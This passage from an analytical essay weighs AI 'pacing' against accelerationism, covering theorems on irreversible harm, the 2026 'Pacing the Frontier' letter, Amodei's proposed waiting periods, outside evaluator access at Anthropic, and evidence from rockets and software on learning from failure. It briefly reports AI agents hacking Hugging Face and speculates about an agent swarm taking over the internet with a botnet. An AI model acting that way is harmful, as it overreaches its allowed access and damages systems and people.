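Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They considered agents that are guaranteed to eventually act about as well as someone who already knew how the world worked, in any of a very broad range of possible worlds. Such an agent can never entirely stop experimenting, because an action it has neglected might be the best one. If there are traps, it will eventually fall into one. They proved that the agent will eventually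 be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided that it never reaches a situation so good that no experiment could improve on it.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe one that weighs the likely gain from each experiment against the risk. It explores early on, but after a disappointing result at the hundredth step it decides that further exploration isn't worth the forgone reward, so it may miss something better.

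The theorem limits the idea that people can try everything and stay safe, but it applies to an extreme case, since no accelerationist proposes trying every possible action forever. It is also about a single agent, whereas a society contains many. If one company falls into a trap, the others can learn from its failure, which is the benefit Wildavsky saw in letting parts take risks for the sake of the whole. The result applies to humanity only if one developer's mistake can trap everyone.

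Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell found a more hopeful result in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Their agent tries to avoid catastrophe in every round. It can ask a mentor what to do a limited number of times and apply what it learns to similar situations. They proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of rounds forever or face near-certain catastrophe. But if an agent could learn the mentor's behavior in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, their agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

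A trainee pilot learns in much this way from an instructor who already knows which manoeuvres are fatal, but the developers of the first superintelligent AI would have no such instructor. They could consult experts on weaker systems, but they would be assuming that the two situations are similar.

### Permanent harm that people survive

People could study some harms afterwards but not reverse them. The clearest example is harm from publishing a model's weights. A company that later finds a dangerous fault would have to persuade everyone with a copy to replace it, including people who find the fault useful. Others can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. A company that withholds a model this year can still publish it next year, and economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping that choice open.

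Knowledge is at least as hard to take back. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published their work, although scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Publication could help other scientists learn from the mistake, but it could also help anyone who wanted to repeat it.

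The physicist Michael Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for instructions that are simple and cheap to follow and would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, says that nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to find some eventually and thinks superintelligent AI would speed up the search. Whether instructions are ruinous depends partly on what defences exist, since a virus that would devastate one population may not harm an immune one. If no defence were possible, he thinks people could protect themselves only by not doing the research that would lead to the discovery.

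Dependence develops more slowly. A hospital can replace its radiologists with an AI system and keep the old scanners in case it wants to switch back. After twenty years, though, there may be few radiologists left to hire and nobody to train new ones. The change is reversible in principle, but it becomes harder to reverse every year.

Entrenched power could block correction altogether. Popper valued democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, which is a kind of trial and error. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes and discusses Buterin's argument that AI could remove the checks that make this possible. A dictator needs soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey, but would not need them if machines did the fighting and the surveillance. Nielsen is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft, which know far more about people than the East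 German secret police did, do not behave much worse. The means to abuse power evidently don't always lead to abuse, but if people wrongly expected restraint from those who held such power, they would have less chance to correct the mistake.

Avoiding one of these harms can make another more likely. Keeping models secret prevents copies from spreading but leaves power with the few companies that own them. Publishing them spreads that power, but nobody can recall the copies afterward.

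### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Cars, for example, were easy to restrict when there were few of them, but a century later people had built whole suburbs where it was inconvenient to live without one.

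Accelerationists can use the first half of the dilemma to support their case for finding failures early, while few people depend on the technology. Their opponents can use the second half to argue that if a technology becomes difficult to control as it spreads, people should slow its spread until they know more.

A made-up example shows how much the speed of adoption matters. Suppose that 5% of schools use an AI tutor, and that it takes three years to discover that the tutor harms pupils' ability to concentrate. If the number of schools using it grows by 25% a year, about 10% of schools will have it by then, compared with 40% if the number doubles every year. A company that expands faster gains far more experience, but most of it comes before anyone can interpret it.

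Collingridge's advice fits neither camp well. He thought people should prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and should keep alternatives available. Banning experiments would conflict with this advice, as would making every school dependent on one company's tutor. John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, had given similar advice in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Nielsen quotes at length. Von Neumann hoped for "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" but blamed the crisis on the speed of progress.

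### Lives lost to delay, and the problem of proof

The deaths that accelerationists blame on delay are irreversible too, so anyone who raises this objection has to account for them. Nielsen shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology down. The objection still has an advantage, because a society that has waited too long can notice the mistake and speed up, which an extinct one can't do. But this advantage shrinks if the delay becomes hard to end, as Andreessen believes happened with nuclear power.

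Nielsen's view is useful here because he does not want to stop technological progress. He worked on AI for years, wrote a book about neural networks and later wondered whether he should take it offline. He says that if superintelligent AI were not in prospect, he would probably leave the dangers of technology to future generations. He also notes that people have given up profitable technologies, including asbestos and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, without giving up progress. Those examples also support trial and error, because people discovered the harm by using the products and survived to ban them.

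Accelerationists also complain that the probabilities are speculative. No AI catastrophe has ever killed everyone, so the 1% in a calculation like the one above could as easily be one in a million or one in two. Nielsen accepts that demanding a detailed case is reasonable. He notes that when Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wanted to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could say which materials might explode and why.

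He thinks a warning about superintelligence can't meet that standard, for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, it doesn't take a superintelligence to find it. Those who know of a plausible route are reluctant to publish it, and a convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster it predicted. This explains why good evidence might be missing even if the danger is real, but it isn't evidence of the danger, and someone could make much the same excuse for an imaginary one.

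Another complaint is that a rule against any chance of ruin would have forbidden many things that turned out well. An essay published by IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, objects that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat and ignores the opportunities that radical change could bring. It considers the death of a large part of humanity much more likely than extinction. Survivors could learn from such a disaster, but few people would accept that many deaths for the sake of the lesson.

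The complaint about the precautionary principle is right, but it doesn't apply to the most prominent critics. Bostrom warns that strong versions of the principle, including those that assign the burden of proof, can become unreasonably simplistic. Yudkowsky would tolerate odds that would horrify most regulators. Calculating the cumulative risk of extinction doesn't require the principle either. If each trial had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, 50 trials would carry a total risk of about one in 20 million, and the benefits could easily justify it. A critic who wants to stop a particular AI system therefore has to show that its risk is far larger than that, and can't do so by pointing out that extinction is permanent.

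## The case for pacing AI so that learning keeps up

Some people who want AI progress to slow down agree with much of the accelerationist argument, including that nobody can foresee every failure and that people learn by trying things. But they think AI companies now run trials faster than anyone can learn from them. They propose pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable systems improve.

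### More trials than anyone can study

A company could release AI models faster than it can learn from them. Suppose each new model has 12 faults that need investigating, and the company's staff can investigate four a month. If the company releases a model every three months, they finish investigating each model's faults just as the next model comes out. If it releases one every month, they still investigate 48 faults a year, but another 96 are waiting by the end of December. The faster company can choose the worst 48 to investigate, but it doesn't learn more in total, and it builds each model knowing less about the previous one.

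An accelerationist would reply that AI can help with the backlog. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describe a test in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. If safety research speeds up as much as everything else, the backlog need not grow. But the test is weak evidence that it will, because it covered one problem on which progress is easy to measure, and much of the work on a new model is finding out what to measure.

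Governments have a backlog too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A legislature could easily spend four years on one law. In the same amount of time, Amodei says, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

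### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that senior executives were among the signatories. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list made that day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.

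Despite its broader title, the letter is only about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It asks for the means to slow that process down if this ever becomes necessary, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported it in similar terms, saying that the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that companies and governments have to work out how to cooperate in advance, because it will be too late to do so once they need to.

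Automated research matters to the argument from learning because people learn about a model partly by building it. An engineer who spends months on a training run notices oddities that no test was designed to detect. If AI systems do that work in a week, the company may know less about the resulting model, even if it is a better one.

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman told a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). He hoped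 that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards.

### What Amodei would do with the time

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the fullest argument that people would learn more if AI progress were slower. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models could barely act in the world and weren't capable of much deception. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people build it badly. He thinks companies could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability and spent it on alignment.

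Amodei's argument is a good answer to Nora Belrose's objection that a pause would leave researchers with nothing new to learn from. She was writing about GPT-4, and he more or less agrees with her about that period. If he is right about current models, researchers now need more time to study them and have less need of new ones. But this is his judgement as the head of an AI company, and he doesn't estimate how much remains to be learned. His argument also depends on the lessons from today's models holding for stronger ones.

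According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder would use the time gained by pacing to make AI companies' operations more reliable, improve alignment, study what happens inside the models, and test them for longer.

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. First, he says AI's growing ability to build its own successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, he points to the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage. He thinks a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess about future models, though it is based on a real incident.

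He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

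Amodei insists that pacing is different from halting. Under pacing, companies would keep training more capable models but would have to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would check that they had. During a pause, companies would stop training more capable models until some date or decision allowed them to start again. Pacing partly avoids the sudden jump that Belrose feared at the end of a pause, since developers would go on using better chips as they arrived. Strict limits could still cause such a jump if governments lifted them quickly.

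### A threshold for slowing down

Fist and Khan do not think the case for slowing down is proven yet. They take the July letter to imply that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow it would be a good response. They find the first two claims plausible enough to prepare for. They think pacing might be justified if automation made progress much faster than it is today. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking alarmed governments and companies, was one large jump. If such jumps came every week or every day, defenders could not keep up.

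They are particularly worried about biology. A company can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have an equally good model, but nobody can fix people's immune systems that quickly. Better masks and vaccines also take time to make and distribute. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published their analysis, says he loves AI but sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses.

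Under their version of pacing, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous, with thresholds based on careful analysis. It would then encourage companies to move people and computing power away from that research. Some of these resources would go into spreading existing AI through the economy, and some into safety research and defences such as patching widely used software.

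The threshold is the cleverer part, because people who disagree about when full automation will arrive can accept the same rule. The limit applies only once full automation arrives, so people who think that is decades away give up very little by agreeing to it, while people who expect it next year get protection.

The second part should appeal to accelerationists, including Matthew Barnett, who gave examples of technologies that became safer through wide use. Fist and Khan say that limiting the automation of AI research need not slow innovation overall, because the same talent could produce inventions in other fields. They also suggest that good preparation might let AI improve faster and spread more widely than it does now. This fits Rao's slogan that slow AI turns out to be fast AI.

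It is less clear how the government would bring about the move. A researcher who designs training methods can't simply start designing vaccines, and a company may prefer to leave the money unspent. Fist and Khan leave open which research the limits should cover and whether the government should try to influence where the resources go. They mostly advise preparation, such as making companies disclose how far they have automated their research and developing technology that can verify an agreement. Without this preparation, they expect a frightened public to demand something cruder. They mention a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would hold back medical uses of AI along with the dangerous research.

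### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a more definite rule. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for frontier companies based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed third party would test models, and regulators could block those with unacceptable risks.
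- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have access similar to an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** A company could not use a much more capable model to improve the next generation for an initial 60 to 90 days.
- **Safety to match ability.** Regulators could stop the training or use of a model that had passed a certain level of ability without meeting the safety standards for that level.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the waiting period would give human researchers time to examine a new model before it helped build another. An agency could extend the waiting period. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

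The effect of a wait depends on how quickly AI can build its successor. Suppose that the newest model does all the work on the next one and can't begin until the wait is over. Then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build the next model + days of waiting).

| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
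| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait between generations removes less than one generation a year if each model takes half a year to build, but if each takes five days, it cuts the number from 73 a year to about four. The rule barely slows development at ordinary speeds and becomes strict only if AI research speeds up enormously, which is when people would most need the time. Those who doubt that this will happen have little reason to fear the rule.

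The table overstates the effect, because a company could keep improving its methods with the previous model while it waited. The rule also limits how often a new generation appears, but not how much better each one is. A company could respond with fewer, larger jumps, which are harder to learn from. The fifth principle is meant to address that, but Amodei doesn't say what the levels of ability should be or how much safety each would require.

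Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading the second essay he changed the figure to 85. He wants the driver to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that recursive self-improvement would take six generations to reach a dangerous level. In that case, the 14-day rule would add 84 days in all, while the proposed law would add between 12 and 18 months.

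In Häggström's analogy, the driver has no idea where the edge is, and slowing down doesn't help him see it. Amodei expects researchers to see further ahead as they study each model. He also believes that companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, who supports much of the proposed law, finds no explanation for that belief in the new essay. He adds that Amodei promises to stop if the belief proves wrong, but doesn't explain why he expects to find out.

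### China's share of the extra time

Rivalry with China is a serious objection to pacing because Chinese companies may use the extra time to catch up. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay is almost a quarter of a six-month lead. Four 90-day waits come to nearly a year, which could erase even a 12-month lead if Chinese companies didn't wait as well. The most advanced models would then come from Chinese laboratories, which American evaluators cannot enter, and Americans would learn less about such models than they do now.

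Amodei shares the worry, which is one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. He proposes slowing China too, by restricting its access to advanced chips and making it harder to steal or copy American models. Copying also weakens the objection a little, since a laboratory that relies on American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

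However, these controls make cooperation harder because the Chinese government can see them as an attempt to hold the country back. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper *Global Times* read them this way, accusing Amodei of wanting to curb China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The US and Chinese governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this is a much smaller step than agreeing on a speed.

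Fist and Khan face the same difficulty. One of their seven recommendations is to extend the American lead so that the country has more time to manage the risks. A reader asked how this fits with moving effort away from ever more capable models. Export controls would be one way to do both, because they extend the lead by slowing the country behind.

### Who would benefit from the rules

Opponents also suspect the companies' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories shape them and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. An agency that can extend a waiting period when it finds a danger could also extend one because a minister dislikes the company.

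Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would not cover a small firm building products. A newcomer would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage makes it easier for companies to agree, and it is also what one would expect a leading company to want. Independent evaluation would reduce some of the suspicion of self-interest, because outsiders could check whether a company was using the time for safety.

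Another objection is that a company worried about speed can slow down on its own, without a law. Mark Zuckerberg would add that customers already push companies towards AI that does what people want. Amodei has some sympathy with this, and describes companies competing to behave well, which he calls the "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

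He still thinks voluntary action is not enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone. He wants AI safety rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. Events in the autumn of 2026 gave his view some support. While Anthropic delayed its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that slows down alone gets more time to study its own models, but schools and hospitals still have to adapt to its competitors' models, which keep arriving at the old speed.

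Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. This would keep customers from misusing the new models, but the public would learn nothing from them, as with other internal use. Fist and Khan warn that a growing gap between the models a company keeps and those it sells could give it a dangerous amount of power. Slowing the development of new abilities is better for learning than slowing only their release.

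### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't hold a company to a limit on how fast it develops AI unless they can see what it is doing. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, which had also reviewed OpenAI's systems, office space, company computers and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

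Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. Experts were also uneasy that the companies choose their own reviewers. Mowshowitz concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

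Under the arrangement, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Evaluators can measure the speed of research this way but have no power to reduce it.

### What had slowed by December 2026

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also postponed full internal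 use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it could detect misuse better.

Anthropic appears to have used some of the time as pacing's supporters would want. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It didn't say how serious the issues were, so the total could include anything from a loose permission on an old file to an open route to the model's weights.

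Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, is more sceptical. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training begins. Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had also listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blogger takes this as a reason to believe that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

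Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases are consistent with the delay, because a model trained before a slowdown can still be released during it. Starting pretraining later would affect the models that customers receive in 2027, unless Anthropic makes up the six weeks elsewhere. Its smaller-scale research continued throughout.

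## Whether more trials teach faster: rockets, software, driverless cars

Accelerationists expect people to learn more when trials come faster, while supporters of pacing think AI companies already move too fast for that to hold. AI's history is too short to settle the question, but researchers have followed grant applicants, rocket makers and programmers through long series of attempts, and two driverless car companies have tried the same technology in the same city.

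### Why some people improve and others repeat themselves

In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), Yin, Wang and colleagues assembled three very large records of people trying again after failing.

| Field | Attempts | Who made them | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical research grants, 1985–2015 | 776,721 applications | 139,091 researchers | Getting the money |
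| Start-ups, 1970–2016 | 58,111 companies | 253,579 people | A stock market flotation or a high-value sale |
| Terrorism, 1970–2017 | 170,350 attacks | 3,178 organisations | Killing at least one person |

The researchers compared those who eventually succeeded with those who failed and then didn't try again for at least five years. The two groups were about the same size. They had failed about as many times in a row, and their first attempts had been equally good, so persistence and early talent don't explain why only one group succeeded.

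The groups did differ in the time between attempts. Among those who later succeeded, the gaps grew shorter with each failure, and the groups already differed at the second one. Their work also improved between the first and second attempts, although the improvement was not statistically significant for grant applicants. The others showed no such pattern.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A grant application has many parts, such as a budget and a data plan. For each part, the applicant either writes a new version, which takes time and may turn out worse, or reuses the best version from the last few attempts. Someone who looks back over too few attempts keeps losing good versions and having to start again. Someone who looks back over enough of them keeps the good parts and rewrites only the weak ones, so each application takes less time:

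time for attempt *n* ÷ time for the first attempt ≈ *n*^(−γ),

where γ (gamma) measures how quickly the applicant speeds up. If γ is 0.5, the ninth application takes about a third as long as the first. In the model, the change from stagnation to progress is abrupt, so two people with almost the same habits can end up with very different results.

This is a problem for the accelerationist argument because it reverses cause and effect. People in the model speed up because they have learned. The model does not imply that a researcher forced to apply twice as often would learn twice as much, and one who rushed might throw away the parts that worked. The model's unsuccessful applicants make more changes than the successful ones, many of them to parts that were already good.

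The records are observational, and the model leaves out much, including what people learn from other people's failures. The terrorism data also show that learning can make the world more dangerous, because an organisation that learns quickly gets better at whatever it is trying to do, which may have nothing to do with safety.

### What rocket makers learned from failure

Rocket makers should learn well from failure, because a failed launch is hard to overlook. In *Failing to learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004 and found that they learned more from failures than from successes. The organisations also forgot the lessons of success sooner than those of failure, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

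If that is right, extra trials are most useful when some of them fail. But the finding is less secure than it looks. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the statistical method common in this kind of research, including Madsen and Desai's, on made-up data. Each attempt in a series of 1,000 had a 1% chance of failing, whatever had happened before, so there was no learning to find. Yet in one series the method estimated that each past failure cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, more than the original risk.

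Grouping the attempts by how many failures came before them helps show why. Each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because a failure starts the next group. Only the last group can end without one. Within a group, failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and each failure then seems to reduce the danger.

Using a method that avoids this problem, the same study found no direct evidence that liver transplant teams learned from failed operations. In some versions of the analysis, a failure even made another one more likely. This doesn't refute Madsen and Desai, since the study did not reanalyse their launches, and their extra controls may have reduced the error. A transplant can also fail because the patient was very ill, which teaches the surgeon little, while a lost rocket usually leads to months of investigation. Rocket makers probably do learn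 from failure, but Madsen and Desai's statistics are not a reliable measure of how much.

### Three failures and a fourth launch

SpaceX's first rocket, the small Falcon 1, is a favourite example of learning by failing. In March 2006 a corroded nut let fuel leak, and the engine caught fire. A year later, fuel sloshing in the second stage sent the rocket out of control. In August 2008 leftover thrust from a new first-stage engine pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. Engineers lengthened the pause before separation, and the fourth Falcon 1 reached orbit eight weeks after the collision.

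Each launch exposed a fault that the previous one had ended too early to reveal, and the corrections worked. But speed explains little of this progress. SpaceX took 12 months to make its second attempt and another 16 to make its third. The fourth came quickly because the engineers understood the fault and could correct it by changing the timing, which fits Yin and colleagues' idea that people speed up once they know what to keep from earlier attempts.

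Elon Musk had planned to pay for three launches, and SpaceX had to scrape together the money for a fourth. Companies that ran out of money after three failures don't become examples in arguments about innovation. Suppose that 100 companies each build a rocket with a 20% chance of reaching orbit on each launch, and that none of them learns anything between launches. About ten will fail three times and succeed on the fourth launch, as SpaceX did. Another 41 will fail all four times. Anyone who studied only the ten would conclude that companies learn a great deal from failed launches.

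SpaceX's engineers found and corrected faults, so its success was more than luck. But others tried a similar approach with less success. Astra Space, a Californian company that built cheap rockets and expected to lose some, reached orbit on two of seven attempts before retiring its rocket in 2022.

### Starship and the cost of a new version

Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, flew 15 times between April 2023 and November 2026. SpaceX wants to use mechanical arms on the launch tower to catch both the booster, which lifts the rocket off the ground, and the ship, which goes on into space. Ten flights succeeded and five failed, and each failure came within the first three flights of a new version.

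| Version | Flights | Failed launches | Boosters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–6 | Flights 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Second | 7–11 | Flights 7, 8 and 9 | 2 |
| Third | 12–15 | None | 0 |

SpaceX learned quickly within each version. The first launch wrecked the pad, so the company installed a system to drench it with water before the second. By the fifth flight, the company could catch a booster. Then it redesigned the ship, and three launches in a row failed.

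SpaceX gave separate causes for the failures on Starship Flights 7, 8 and 9. On Flight 7, in January 2025, the ship vibrated several times more strongly than it had in tests, which led to leaks and fires, according to *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*. The company strengthened the fuel lines and added vents and a nitrogen system to prevent fires. Flight 8 took off 49 days after Flight 7, and an engine failed. On Flight 9, in May, a part that helped keep the fuel tank pressurized broke. Astronomy's *SpaceX dissects Starship issues ahead of Flight 10* reports that nobody had caught damage to the part before the flight.

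Whether SpaceX was repeating the same failure depends on what counts as the same fault. The company called the causes of the first two losses "distinctly different", as quoted in Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Ninth Starship Test Flight Delivers Mixed Results*. But Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its ‘Exploding Starships’ Problem?* (2025) argues that all three ships suffered essentially the same kind of mishap, with leaks, fires or explosions in the fuel system. Some engineers suspected that SpaceX had made the ship too light to withstand the forces on it. If so, strengthening one pipe would only cause the next weakest part to fail instead. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell pointed out that every added part also makes the ship heavier and reduces what it can carry.

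SpaceX did some of its most useful learning on the ground. After Flight 8 it ran more than 100 long engine firings, according to The Space Bucket's *We Now Know Exactly What Caused The Loss of Starship Flight 8*. After Flight 9 its engineers reproduced the failure of the broken part and redesigned the part. In June another ship blew up on a test stand because inspectors had missed damage to a nitrogen tank, and SpaceX tightened its inspections. Flight 10 then succeeded. By then the gaps between flights had grown from 49 days to 82 and then 91, though the last delay was partly due to the explosion. One series of flights can't show that the extra time led to the success, but this one doesn't support the idea that shorter gaps helped.

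The third version brought another setback. The boosters on Flights 12 and 13 hit the sea at high speed after engines failed to relight, and the one on Flight 14 came down gently in the water. On Flight 15, in November 2026, SpaceX abandoned a planned catch. Infostart's *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (2026) attributes this to a fault in guidance, navigation and control, while other accounts say the booster was short of fuel. SpaceX had caught boosters of older versions, most recently in March 2025, but had yet to catch one of the new version. The ship on Flight 15, however, put 26 satellites into orbit and was caught by the tower about 22 hours after launch, which no Starship had done before.

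Few organisations could afford to learn this way. SpaceX has invested at least $15 billion of its own money in Starship, and NASA has committed about $3.2 billion, according to Business Today's *SpaceX Starship's 15th test flight*. Outsiders also bore some of the risk. Airliners had to avoid falling debris, and *FAA Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation Closed* (Patton, 2025) reports minor damage to a vehicle in the Turks and Caicos Islands but no injuries to the public.

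SpaceX's Falcon 9 shows how reliable a settled design can become over many flights. Earlier versions flew 56 times. SpaceX lost one payload in flight and another on the launch pad, and another mission partly failed. The current version had flown 650 times by late November 2026, with one failure. This supports Matthew Barnett's point that technologies become safer through wide use, but SpaceX achieved that record by repeatedly flying much the same rocket.

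### Frequent releases in software

Software teams can run more trials in a week than a rocket maker can in a decade. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys technology workers every year about how often their teams release software and how often a release goes wrong.

DORA's 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, surveyed nearly 5,000 people and found that greater use of AI was associated with more software delivered but less stable releases. In the 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability. AI users seem to have learned to work faster within a year, but they had not yet learned to avoid the extra failures.

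The 2024 report also found that the best-performing teams, about a fifth of the sample, released software several times a day. Around 5% of their changes caused a failure, and they recovered in less than an hour. The weakest quarter released software between once a month and once every six months. Their failure rate was 40%, and they needed at least a week to recover. This is good evidence that teams can release software often and keep it reliable, as Google's engineers found with error budgets.

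These figures don't show that releasing more often makes software reliable. A team with thorough automatic tests can safely release every hour, but a team that copied its schedule without the tests would probably break things every hour. The two middle groups also don't fit the pattern of more frequent releases going with fewer failures. Teams that released between daily and weekly had a failure rate of 20%, twice that of teams that released between weekly and monthly. All the figures come from people's reports about their own teams.

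### When AI writes more than people can read

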